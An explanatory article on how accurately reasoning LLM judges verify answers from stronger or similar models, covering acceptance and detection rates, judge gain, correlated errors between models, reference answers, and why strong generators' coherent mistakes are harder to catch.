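# How well reasoning judges check the answers of stronger or similar AI models

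## What a reasoning judge does and how its accuracy is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue the text it is given, which lets it answer questions. An LLM judge is an LLM that evaluates another model's answers. It reads a question and an answer and decides whether the answer is correct, or it reads two answers and decides which is better. Many researchers call the judge a verifier. The model that wrote the answers is the generator. A reasoning judge writes out its thinking step by step, called a chain of thought, before it gives a verdict.

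Developers use judges because human checking is slow and many questions have no answer key. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) lists model evaluation, data filtering and training rewards among the common uses. Judges also choose which answer to keep when a generator writes several to the same question.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek used its own judges to train a proof-writing model, select its best proofs and compare it with other models. The company trained a judge to read mathematical proofs without a reference solution and score them 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). That score was the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. For the hardest competition problems, the trained model wrote 64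 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then kept refining the best-scoring proofs until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds had gone by. Mathematicians marked the competition proofs, but DeepSeek's own judge graded a comparison on 91 in-house problems, in which DeepSeek's model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### One judgement from start to finish

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete example. In the example's problem, Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even.

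The generator is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It lists the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), identifies 2 as the only even one, and concludes that the sum can be even only if both numbers are odd. This overlooks the case in which Paul and Jesse both choose 2. The remaining steps are sound. GPT-4o counts 25 pairs of odd primes among the 36 possible pairs and answers 25/36. The correct count is 26 pairs, which gives 13/18.

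The judge is Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. It receives the problem and GPT-4o's whole response, but not the correct answer. Its instructions are to act impartially, look for mistakes, explain its thinking and then label the response correct or incorrect. Working through the response in order, the judge repeats the claim that both numbers must be odd, confirms the 36 and the 25, describes the response as "logically sound and mathematically accurate", and accepts it.

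The researchers know this verdict is wrong because they have the answer key, which they withheld from the judge. Most experiments on judges work this way. The judge doesn't have the correct answer, just as it wouldn't in practice, but the researchers can still mark every verdict.

Experiments differ in what the judge sees besides the question and the answer. In *Variation in Verification*, it sees the generator's reasoning. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), it sees only the question, the answer options and the option the generator picked. Seeing an explanation can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three small commercial models judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems without reasoning first. The models were right 55% of the time when they saw the answer alone and 85% of the time when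 they also saw the generator's explanation. Some of that gain comes from the sampling, because the researchers chose the items so that answer-only verdicts would be right on about half of them. The 19 undergraduates who judged the same items were slightly less accurate with the explanation (81%) than without it (84%).

Studies also differ in what they count as correct. Zhou and colleagues mark a response correct if its final answer matches the key, which is easy to check. Shao and colleagues object that a model can reach the right number through faulty logic, and that a proof often has no final number to compare. Their judge therefore grades the argument. Unless stated otherwise, the rates below are for final answers.

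### A verdict on one answer and a choice between two

When a judge compares two answers and exactly one is correct, guessing is right 50% of the time, compared with 25% when it must pick the one correct answer from four. Current judges do far better than guessing. Subramanian reports that Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning picked the right answer in 94.7% of the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, a standard test for judges.

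When a judge compares two answers, their order can sway the result. Kev-4B, a small judge that outputs a probability and writes no reasoning, changed 38.6% of its JudgeBench verdicts when Subramanian swapped the answers. The strongest judges of that type changed between 7.7% and 12.9% of theirs. Subramanian therefore ran every pair in both orders.

A judge that scores well at picking the better of two answers might still accept the worse one if it saw that answer alone. A judge that must pick one also cannot report that both are wrong, as they often are on hard problems. Most of the measures below therefore apply to verdicts on single answers.

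### The measures

The **acceptance rate on correct answers**, *t*, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The **detection rate** is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The formulas are simpler with *f*, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, so the detection rate is 1 − *f*. A judge with *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.40 accepts 95 of every 100 correct answers and 40 of every 100 wrong ones. Papers often call *t* the true positive rate, sensitivity or recall, *f* the false positive rate or false acceptance rate, and the detection rate the true negative rate.

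Raw accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. If *p* is the generator's own accuracy, then

raw accuracy = p·t + (1 − p)·(1 − f).

Raw accuracy depends heavily on *p*, the share of the generator's answers that are correct. Zhu and colleagues give the standard example: when a model is right on 90% of questions, a judge that accepts every answer without reading it has a raw accuracy of 90%, even though it catches no errors. The better the generator, the higher this judge's raw accuracy.

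**Balanced accuracy** removes *p* by averaging the two rates:

balanced accuracy = (t + (1 − f)) / 2.

A judge that accepts every answer, rejects every answer, or guesses at random scores 50% on this measure. Zhou and colleagues use it to compare judges of different ability, and report the two rates separately when they vary the difficulty of the problems or the strength of the generator. Where possible, they tested judges on four correct and four wrong responses per problem and generator, so that neither kind would dominate.

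Balanced accuracy shows how well a judge separates right from wrong, but a user who keeps only the accepted answers wants to know how many of those are correct. This is the judge's **precision**. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, of which 1,000·p are correct. The judge accepts 1,000·p·t correct answers and 1,000·(1 − p)·f wrong ones. Dividing the accepted correct answers by all accepted answers gives

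precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

**Judge gain** is precision minus *p*, or how much more accurate the accepted answers are than the generator's answers without a judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure as verifier gain.

The table applies these formulas to three invented judges, each reading the answers of a generator that is right 90% of the time.

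| Judge | t | f | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Judge gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 50% | 90% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0 |
| Reads with some care | 0.9 | 0.2 | 89% | 85% | 97.6% | +7.6 points |

The careful judge has slightly lower raw accuracy than the judge that accepts everything, but it is the only one of the three worth using.

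Precision is easier to understand as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the odds before judging, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplied by *t* / *f*. For the careful judge, that is 9 × 4.5 = 40.5 to 1. The judge affects these odds only through the ratio *t* / *f*, and judge gain is positive only if *t* exceeds *f*.

Judges without an answer key can greatly overestimate a model's accuracy. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), models judged answers to numerical questions about perovskite solar cells, of which only 20.4% were correct. A judge with the answer key in its prompt estimated that 20.1% were correct. Without the key, Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers and estimated the generator's accuracy at 48.4%, while Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers and estimated it at 62.1%.

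Those figures imply that Qwen3-14B accepted about 59% of the correct answers and Qwen3-8B about 78%, which gives judge gains of roughly 4 and 5 points. The larger model is ahead on raw accuracy, at about 55% against 49%, but the smaller one is ahead on balanced accuracy and judge gain. A judge that rejected every answer would beat both on raw accuracy, with 79.6%. The same study reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement). The smaller model is also slightly ahead on kappa, at 0.112 against 0.087, though both values are poor.

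Judge gain cannot exceed 1 − p, so a judge can gain at most 10 points on a generator that is right 90% of the time. With *t* and *f* unchanged, the careful judge in the table would gain 31.8 points on a generator that is right half the time. Some of the decline in judge gain as generators improve therefore comes from how judge gain is calculated, and only the detection rate can show whether the judge is also missing a larger share of errors.

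Precision also doesn't measure how many correct answers the judge rejects. A judge that accepted one correct answer in a hundred and no wrong ones would have perfect precision, but a user with the generator that is right 90% of the time would need about 111 attempts, on average, to get one accepted answer.

Pooling answers across problems can also make a judge look more useful than it is. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time on the easy half of a test and 10% of the time on the hard half, and the judge accepts every answer to the easy problems and none to the hard ones. Precision over the whole test is 90% and the generator's accuracy is 50%, an apparent gain of 40 points, although the judge has not improved the answer to any single problem. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by computing the gain separately for each problem. They filter 64 answers to each problem and use the unfiltered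 set when the judge rejects them all. In this example, their method gives a gain of zero.

### When the generator is stronger than the judge, or errs like it

A judge's *t* and *f* both depend on whose answers it is reading, and there is particular reason to expect *f* to rise in two situations.

In one of them, the generator is more capable than the judge, meaning it solves more of the problems itself. A weaker judge can still be useful because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, multiplying two primes to confirm a factorization is trivial, while finding them may be very hard. Cost is another reason to use a weaker judge. In Subramanian's tests, judging sixteen candidate answers to one prompt cost about 8 cents with GPT-5.6 in its reasoning mode and 13 cents with Claude Opus 5.5, and training or large-scale selection can require thousands of such judgements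 at a time. For the most capable model in existence, there is no stronger judge. Some researchers also hope for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a model trained on a weaker model's labels comes to outperform that weaker model.

In the other situation, the generator makes the same mistakes as the judge. A judge that would have forgotten the pair of twos is unlikely to catch a generator that forgets it. Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. Judges are often paired with similar generators in practice. DeepSeek, for example, started training its proof generator from the judge's parameters.

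The two situations often occur together, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, which is stronger than Llama-3.1-8B and comes from the same developer as the judge. Nearly all of the 15 judges in the study showed the same general decline, so the shared developer is unlikely to explain all of it, but a single pair of models is not enough to separate the two causes.

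A high *f*, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, causes different problems depending on how the judge is used. When the judge grades a benchmark, the share of answers it accepts, p·t + (1 − p)·f, is reported as the generator's accuracy, where p is the generator's true accuracy and t is the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers. If *f* is higher for one generator than for another, the two can be ranked in the wrong order. When the judge selects answers, more of the accepted ones are wrong than the user thinks.

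When a judge's scores are used as training rewards, its mistakes affect what the generator learns. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a common reward for open-ended tasks. The judge answers true or false for each item on a weighted checklist, and the reward is the total weight of the items marked true, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Every mistaken "true" on an item with positive weight raises the reward. *Thomson* (2026) uses judges only where no program can check the result, and screens them for random variation in scoring. Such variation adds noise to training without pushing the model in any consistent direction, whereas a judge that reliably accepts one kind of wrong answer pushes the generator toward that error by rewarding it each time.

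## Judges that solve the problem themselves and compare answers

A judge without an answer key often solves the problem itself and compares answers. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o judges a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-3B. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. The question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. When Bob draws, his bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour, and moving either of those two makes the bags match. The probability is therefore 2/6, or 1/3, which was Qwen's answer. GPT-4o correctly counted the six balls and the two favourable ones, but then wrote that Bob must return the particular ball Alice had moved. It gave a probability of 1/5, which doesn't follow even from that claim, and rejected Qwen's answer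 for not matching.

### How comparing answers distorts a generator's score

In the simplest version of this mechanism, the judge solves each question without looking at the generator's answer and accepts that answer only if it matches its own. Suppose each question has one correct answer. The two models can then agree by both being right or by both giving the same wrong answer, so the share of answers the judge accepts is

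judged accuracy = P(both right) + P(both give the same wrong answer).

The generator's true accuracy also has two parts, depending on whether the judge is right as well:

true accuracy = P(both right) + P(generator right, judge wrong).

Subtracting one from the other gives the judge's bias:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(generator right, judge wrong).

Shared mistakes raise the generator's score, and questions that the generator solves and the judge doesn't lower it.

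The table shows this for a judge that is right 70% of the time and two invented generators, one stronger than the judge and one weaker. When the judge and a generator are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| Share of all questions | Stronger generator | Weaker generator |
|---|---|---|
| Generator right (true accuracy) | 80% | 50% |
| Both right | 62% | 42% |
| Only the generator right | 18% | 8% |
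| Only the judge right | 8% | 28% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 22% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 7.2% | 13.2% |
| Judged accuracy | 69.2% | 55.2% |
| Judged minus true accuracy | −10.8 points | +5.2 points |

The judge underrates the stronger generator and overrates the weaker one. It still ranks them correctly, but it shrinks the difference between them from 30 points to 14.

The bias depends on what the generator does with the 30% of questions that the judge gets wrong. Write *w* for the share of all questions that both get wrong, and *q* for the fraction of those on which they give the same wrong answer. The share that only the generator gets right is then 30% − *w*, and the formula becomes

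judged accuracy − true accuracy = (1 + q)·w − 30%.

When *q* is 0.6, the bias is zero if the generator fails 62.5% of the questions that the judge fails. The weaker generator fails 73% of them and the stronger one 40%. A generator that never makes a mistake scores 70%, the judge's own accuracy. A generator can score higher only by repeating some of the judge's mistakes. One that repeated all of them and solved every other question would score 100%.

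The same judge is more useful as a filter than as a grader. Of the answers it accepts from the stronger generator, 89.6% are correct, a judge gain of 9.6 points, compared with 26.1 points for the weaker generator.

### How often two models make the same mistake

How much the judge overrates the weaker generator depends on *q*. If two models chose at random among the three wrong options whenever both got a four-option question wrong, *q* would be one third, and the weaker generator would score 49.3%, slightly below its true accuracy.

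In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. They did this for every pair of models, using published answers from two leaderboards. The one from Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, covered 349 models on 12,032 questions, and the one from Helm, Stanford's evaluation project, covered 71 models on 14,042 questions. Both sets of questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects.

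On Helm, where every question has four options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against one third by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance predicts. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, such as the 97% between two of Meta's Llama models, one of which was built on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

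Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each characteristic of a model pair relates to agreement, holding the others fixed. On Hugging Face, a pair of models with average accuracy, from different companies and with different base architectures, gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more.

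On Helm, accuracy mattered more for two models' agreement than sharing a company, which added only 2.2 points. The regression predicts about 74% agreement when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for an average pair. The characteristics in the regression explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and models whose ratings were closer to human ratings again had more similar errors.

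Accurate models may agree on answers marked wrong for reasons other than a common flaw. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and better models may be more likely to choose them. If the answer key had a mistake, good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Wrong options are also rarely equally tempting, so models would agree more often than chance. But if the key is right, a judge that compares answers still accepts a wrong answer that matches its own, whatever made that answer tempting.

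Kim and colleagues then used the leaderboard answers to simulate judging. On Helm, they took the most accurate model from each company as a judge and used its answers as the answer key for scoring the other models. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate models more accurate than itself, as in the worked example. The overrating was largest for models from the judge's own company. On Hugging Face, where they used one judge for each architecture, the judges also tended to overrate weaker models, especially those of their own family.

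The researchers advise measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades. Judged accuracy *A* equals p·t + (1 − p)·f, and solving for the true accuracy *p* gives

p = (A − f) / (t − f).

In the worked example, the judge accepts 77.5% of the stronger generator's correct answers and 36% of its wrong ones. With these rates, the formula corrects the judged accuracy of 69.2% to the true accuracy of 80%. With the weaker generator's rates (84% and 26.4%), it gives only 74.3%. A correction calibrated on the weaker model would therefore still underrate the stronger one by almost six points.

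*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into the accuracy estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. Measuring the rates requires answers whose correctness is already known, and the judge was supposed to reduce the need for those. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

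### Judges that read the solution

Kim and colleagues' simulation used the judges' own multiple-choice answers in place of verdicts, and the judges never saw a solution. A judge that reads a solution might recognise a correct answer it couldn't have found, or accept a wrong answer it would never have given.

There is good evidence that even judges that read the solutions compare the answers with their own. Zhou and colleagues divided problems into four equal groups by difficulty, measured by how often their 15 models solved each problem. In mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, judges rejected correct answers more often on harder problems. How often they detected errors had no consistent relationship with difficulty.

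This is what one would expect if judges compare answers, since a judge that fails to solve a hard problem will reject the correct answer. To test that explanation, Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts on correct answers at each level of difficulty. Using the answer key, GPT-4.1-mini then looked for verdicts in which GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution. It found such mistakes in 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems. The rest either had another cause or contained a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

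Correct answers to hard problems still fared worse when the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was told to solve each mathematics problem before evaluating the response.

Comparison can't be the whole explanation, however. In open-ended mathematics, two models that make independent mistakes will rarely arrive at the same wrong number, so a judge that only compared answers would reject nearly every wrong one. Yet Qwen2.5-72B missed most of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions, and it seems unlikely to have reached the same wrong answer independently each time. In the earlier example about the first six primes, the judge followed GPT-4o's reasoning and repeated its mistake.

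With the strongest generators, Zhou and colleagues' judges accepted nearly all correct answers but also many wrong ones, and a judge like that overrates a strong generator. Kim and colleagues' simulation gives the opposite result, that judges underrate stronger models. That prediction applies to judges that rely on their own answers, and I don't expect it to hold for judges that the solution can persuade.

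### Whether a judge must be able to solve the problem

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn the comparison mechanism into a formula for how good such a judge can be. Their judge solves the question correctly with probability *c*, independently of the answer it is grading. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the other *k* − 1 possible answers. It accepts an answer only if it matches its own. The judge therefore accepts a correct answer with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1), which gives

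balanced accuracy = ½ · (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)).

Chen and colleagues state the result for AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half. For accept-or-reject verdicts, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

A judge that solves 70% of four-option questions gets a balanced accuracy of 80%. If the answers are open-ended, two wrong answers almost never match, so *k* is effectively infinite and the figure rises to 85%. The judge does better than chance only if it solves questions more often than a guesser would (*c* > 1/*k*). Shared mistakes lower balanced accuracy. If the judge gives the same wrong answer as the generator with probability ρ, balanced accuracy is ½ · (1 + c − ρ), which falls to chance once ρ reaches *c*. The formula that ignores shared mistakes is therefore an upper limit, and solving more questions than a guesser is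 necessary but not sufficient to beat chance.

Chen and colleagues tested the limit on answers from Claude Haiku, with Claude Sonnet and Haiku itself as judges. They first had each judge answer the questions, then compared the highest AUC possible under the formula with the AUC they observed.

| Task | Judge | Questions the judge solved | Upper limit on AUC | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
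| Factual questions, open-ended | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions, open-ended | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Graduate science, 4 options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science, 4 options | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

On research mathematics, Sonnet solved little more than the 20% expected from guessing, and its verdicts were no better than chance. Only Haiku on graduate science scored above the limit. Each of those questions had only one answer to judge, so the researchers had to pool answers across questions, which can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Reading a proposed solution may also have helped Haiku solve questions it couldn't solve alone. Either effect would explain the excess, and the data can't separate them.

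Four open-weight judges from other developers also did badly on the mathematics questions, with AUCs between 0.31 and 0.57. On factual questions their AUCs were between 0.67 and 0.80. Two of the smaller judges solved more of the graduate science questions than the 25% expected from guessing, but still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. MiMo-7B solved 42% and DeepSeek-8B solved 37%, yet their AUCs were 0.47 and 0.48, where chance is 0.5. The samples are small (198 to 360 answers per task in the main experiment), so I would put more weight on the overall pattern than on any one number.

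Published benchmark scores are a poor guide to *c*. Sonnet scored 84.0% on the graduate science questions when Chen and colleagues counted only those it finished within the length limit, and 62.6% when they counted unfinished ones as failures. On a newer set of similar questions, which the model was less likely to have seen in training, it scored 54.7%.

Zhou and colleagues find a looser connection between solving and judging. A judge's balanced accuracy, averaged over all problems, rose almost linearly with its ability to solve them. The same was true of medium-difficulty problems, which the 15 models solved in 40% to 50% of attempts.

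On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, balanced accuracy levelled off near 0.65. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems in the upper half of that range and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but their balanced accuracy as judges was almost the same, at around 0.7. Zhou and colleagues argue that even the best of these models couldn't solve enough of the problems for the extra ability to improve its judging.

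Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy as judges on those problems differed by about 0.1. A model can solve a problem correctly and still miss a subtle error in another model's solution.

Some judges did worse than chance on hard logic problems, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the judges comparing answers. Many of these problems have three possible answers. A judge that always solves them incorrectly rejects every correct answer. When the generator is also wrong, the judge picks the other wrong option about half the time, so it rejects about half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 25%, which matches Chen and colleagues' formula for *c* = 0 and *k* = 3.

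Some answers, such as factorizations, can be checked without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues also mention checking units, a boundary condition or a single step in a proof, and they exclude tasks where such checks suffice from their model. But most quick checks can only show that an answer is wrong, since an answer in the right units, for example, may still be incorrect. So I think a judge that can't solve a problem may be quite good at rejecting careless answers but will rarely have good grounds for accepting an answer.

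### Giving the judge a reference answer

If judges fail because they don't know the correct answer, giving it to them should help. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 business and finance questions that professionals wrote for the study and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models from 2024 answered all of them. Three human annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, reasoning step by step before each verdict.

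The judges had also answered the questions, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows the judges' agreement with the human verdicts on single answers, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Judge got the question right: no reference | Judge got it right: human reference | Judge got it wrong: no reference | Judge got it wrong: human reference |
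|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges were barely better than chance on questions they had got wrong. Not knowing the answer must account for much of this failure, because a human-written reference restored most of the agreement on the same questions. Those questions are presumably harder in general, which might also make the answers harder to judge for other reasons.

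The researchers also gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference, which makes the comparison explicit. When GPT-4o chose between a correct and an incorrect response, this raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had got right, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. The effect was less consistent when judges assessed single answers, with some improving slightly even on questions they had got wrong.

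The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its own human-verified answers worked nearly as well as human-written references (a kappa of 0.61 against 0.69). Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately edited to be wrong. This is a practical problem because models often write the references. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

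Judges given a wrong reference usually follow it. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had models grade physics answers with no solution, with a correct one and with a false one. Every model marked less accurately with a false solution than with none. The models could still tell better answers from worse ones, and the rank correlation between Gemini's marks and the human marks fell only from 0.845 without a solution to 0.744 with a false one.

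Judges occasionally overrule the reference. Krumdick and colleagues found cases in which a judge detected that the reference was wrong and correctly accepted an answer that contradicted it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines the ideal judge as one that decides according to the reference it receives, and by that standard these verdicts are errors. Whether a judge should overrule the reference depends on which of the two is more likely to be right.

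References can also be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges compared 624 answers to open-ended questions with lists of acceptable answers. They wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because a list lacked a valid answer. Rejections were therefore much less reliable than acceptances. For 26 answers that the benchmark had marked incorrect but human annotators considered factually correct, judges given only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 for judges given retrieved facts instead.

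## Why the mistakes of stronger models are harder to catch

A judge with no reference answer has to find a mistake by reading the solution, and some models' mistakes are much easier to find than others'. The fullest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who had each of 15 models answer the same problems and then judge all 15 sets of answers.

### Fifteen generators and fifteen judges

The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's model lines. The open models had 2 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models answered 2,347 mathematics problems from eight benchmarks, 1,196 university-level knowledge questions and 901 questions testing reasoning in ordinary language, 64 times each. Every model judged itself and every other model, giving 225 pairings per subject.

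Comparing detection rates directly would be unfair, because a strong model fails mostly on hard problems while a weak one also fails on easy ones. So Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems that all 15 generators got wrong at least once in their 64 attempts. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. For acceptance rates, they did the same with problems that every generator solved at least once.

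The judges accepted most correct answers whichever model wrote them, at rates that were mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest generators. As generators got stronger, the share of wrong answers the judges caught fell in all three subjects, and by much more than acceptance of correct answers rose. For example, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics solutions but 17% of Qwen3-32B's.

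The fall in detection rates also appeared under several changes to the set-up. Qwen2.5-72B showed the same fall when instructed to solve the problem first, and when instructed to grade step by step. The mathematics results held for Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. The thinking versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which write long reasoning before their verdict, also caught fewer errors as the generators improved. Their detection rates fell from high to middling, while the other judges' fell from high to low, so long reasoning may reduce the effect without removing it.

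Matching the problems doesn't remove mistakes in the answer key. If the key to a problem is wrong, nearly every model will seem to fail it, so the problem stays in the matched set. A strong model's "wrong" answer to it may well be right, and a judge that accepts that answer is counted as missing an error. This distortion grows with the generator's ability. If 1% of a test's keys are wrong, about 1.5% of the answers marked wrong would be right for a generator that is truly wrong on 40% of questions, and about 19% for one that is truly wrong on 4%. But wrong keys can't plausibly account for a fall from 68% to 17%, because about three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct answers.

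### What a strong model's error looks like

Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that accepted GPT-4o's answer to the problem about Paul, Jesse and the first six primes, rejected a wrong answer to the same problem from Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B included the case GPT-4o had missed, in which both people choose 2. It listed three cases correctly: both choose 2 and the sum is even, one chooses 2 and the sum is odd, or neither does and the sum is even. Then it added the probabilities of all three cases, 1/36 + 10/36 + 25/36, and concluded that the sum is always even. The judge noticed that the solution had counted the odd case as even, and it worked out the correct answer, 13/18.

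So the judge was able to solve the problem but still accepted GPT-4o's answer. Llama's solution contradicts itself, which a reader can see without knowing any probability. GPT-4o's solution makes one false claim near the start, that both numbers must be odd, and every later step follows from it. A judge that only checks whether each step follows from the one before will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, it has to look for a counterexample to that claim.

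Zhou and colleagues think this is the general pattern, with strong models making fewer surface errors and carrying their early mistakes coherently through the rest of the solution. To test this, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 98,782 wrong answers, told it the answers were wrong, and asked it to look for three kinds of surface error: self-contradiction, basic mistakes in arithmetic or elementary facts, and the lack of any final answer. It found such errors in a smaller share of the wrong answers from more capable models.

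This fits the explanation but is weaker support than the sample size suggests. GPT-4.1-mini, which looked for faults in the solutions, is itself a language model and may also overlook more of the faults in strong models' work. The test also compares generators, not individual verdicts. A more direct test would take wrong answers from a single generator and check whether judges catch those with surface errors more often than those without.

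### How judge gain collapses while raw accuracy holds steady

A judge's raw accuracy can hide its difficulty in catching a stronger model's mistakes. The table below uses the two detection rates measured for Qwen2.5-72B. The other inputs are invented: the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both generators, the weaker generator is right 40% of the time, and the stronger one 80%. The last column shows the result if the judge caught the stronger generator's errors as often as the weaker one's.

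| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator | Stronger generator, detection unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own accuracy | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Detection rate | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Raw accuracy of the judge | 76.8% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79% | 53.5% | 79% |
| Precision | 65.2% | 81.3% | 91.8% |
| Judge gain | +25.2 points | +1.3 points | +11.8 points |

Raw accuracy barely changes between the first two columns, while judge gain falls from about 25 points to about 1.

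The last column separates two causes of the fall in judge gain. The gain would drop from 25.2 to 11.8 points even if the detection rate stayed the same, and the lower detection rate accounts for the other 10.5 points of the fall. With a detection rate of 0.17, a judge that accepted every correct answer would still gain only 2.8 points on the stronger generator.

A rejection is also weaker evidence of a mistake when the generator is stronger. Out of 1,000 answers from the weaker generator, the judge rejects 448, of which 408 (91%) are wrong. Out of 1,000 from the stronger one, it rejects 114, of which 34 (30%) are wrong.

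### Choosing among sampled answers

When a judge filters a generator's sampled answers, the formula for judge gain shows which generators profit most. With *p* again the generator's accuracy, and *t* and *f* the acceptance rates on correct and wrong answers,

judge gain = p·(1 − p)·(t − f) / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

The gain is zero for a generator that is always wrong or always right. With *t* and *f* fixed, it is largest when the generator's accuracy is p = √f / (√t + √f), which is below one half for any judge with *t* greater than *f*. For *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.32, the gain peaks at 37% accuracy. Weak to middling generators would therefore gain most even if judges caught every generator's errors equally well. Judges catch a smaller share of strong generators' errors, which reduces those generators' gains further.

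Zhou and colleagues found this pattern with GPT-4o as the judge. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering the answers cut the gap between Gemma-2-9B and the larger Gemma-2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Over each subject's full set of problems, filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator in most cases. The weaker generator usually remained behind, as in the table above, where the stronger generator scores 80% without a judge and the weaker one scores 65.2% with a judge.

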